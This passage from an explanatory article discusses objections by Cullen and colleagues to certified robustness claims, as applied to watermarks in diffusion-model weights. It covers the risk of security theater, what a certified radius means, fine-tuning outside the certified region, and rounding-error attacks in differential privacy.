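Cullen and colleagues also object to how researchers present these results. A user who hears that a model has a "certified defence" may drop other protections, and they warn that this could lead to "security theater". They argue that a radius means little without context, because a user can't tell whether a distance of 2 is large or small. A reader who mistook the watermark's radius of 1.48 for a distance between weights would overestimate the protection a hundredfold.

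A third objection is that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see the certificates. Secrecy would probably do little to protect a diffusion model's weights, because the first step of ordinary fine-tuning already takes an attacker outside the certified region.

The main reply to Cullen and colleagues draws on a history they recount. Researchers defended classifiers against single-step attacks, and others responded with multi-step attacks. A new defence countered those, and then someone broke it too. A certificate ends this cycle for the changes it covers, because no later attack can succeed inside the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that even a partial improvement adds security, but they expect the misunderstanding to outweigh that benefit.

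How useful a certificate is depends on whether attackers have a reason to stay inside its radius. Attackers who alter images often do, because a large change to the pixels would be visible. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded generator has no such reason, since nobody looks at the weights and the attacker only needs the generated images to stay good. A certificate with a radius of 0.015 therefore covers only small weight changes, and few attackers would limit themselves to those.

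If a hosted service enforces the certified radius, however, customers can't fine-tune the model's parameters beyond it. A new fine-tuning attack would then not require a patch, provided that the original measurements were sound and the software applied the noise and the distance limit correctly. The software is a real concern. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, which also relies on random noise, and where researchers later found attacks that exploited the way computers round numbers.
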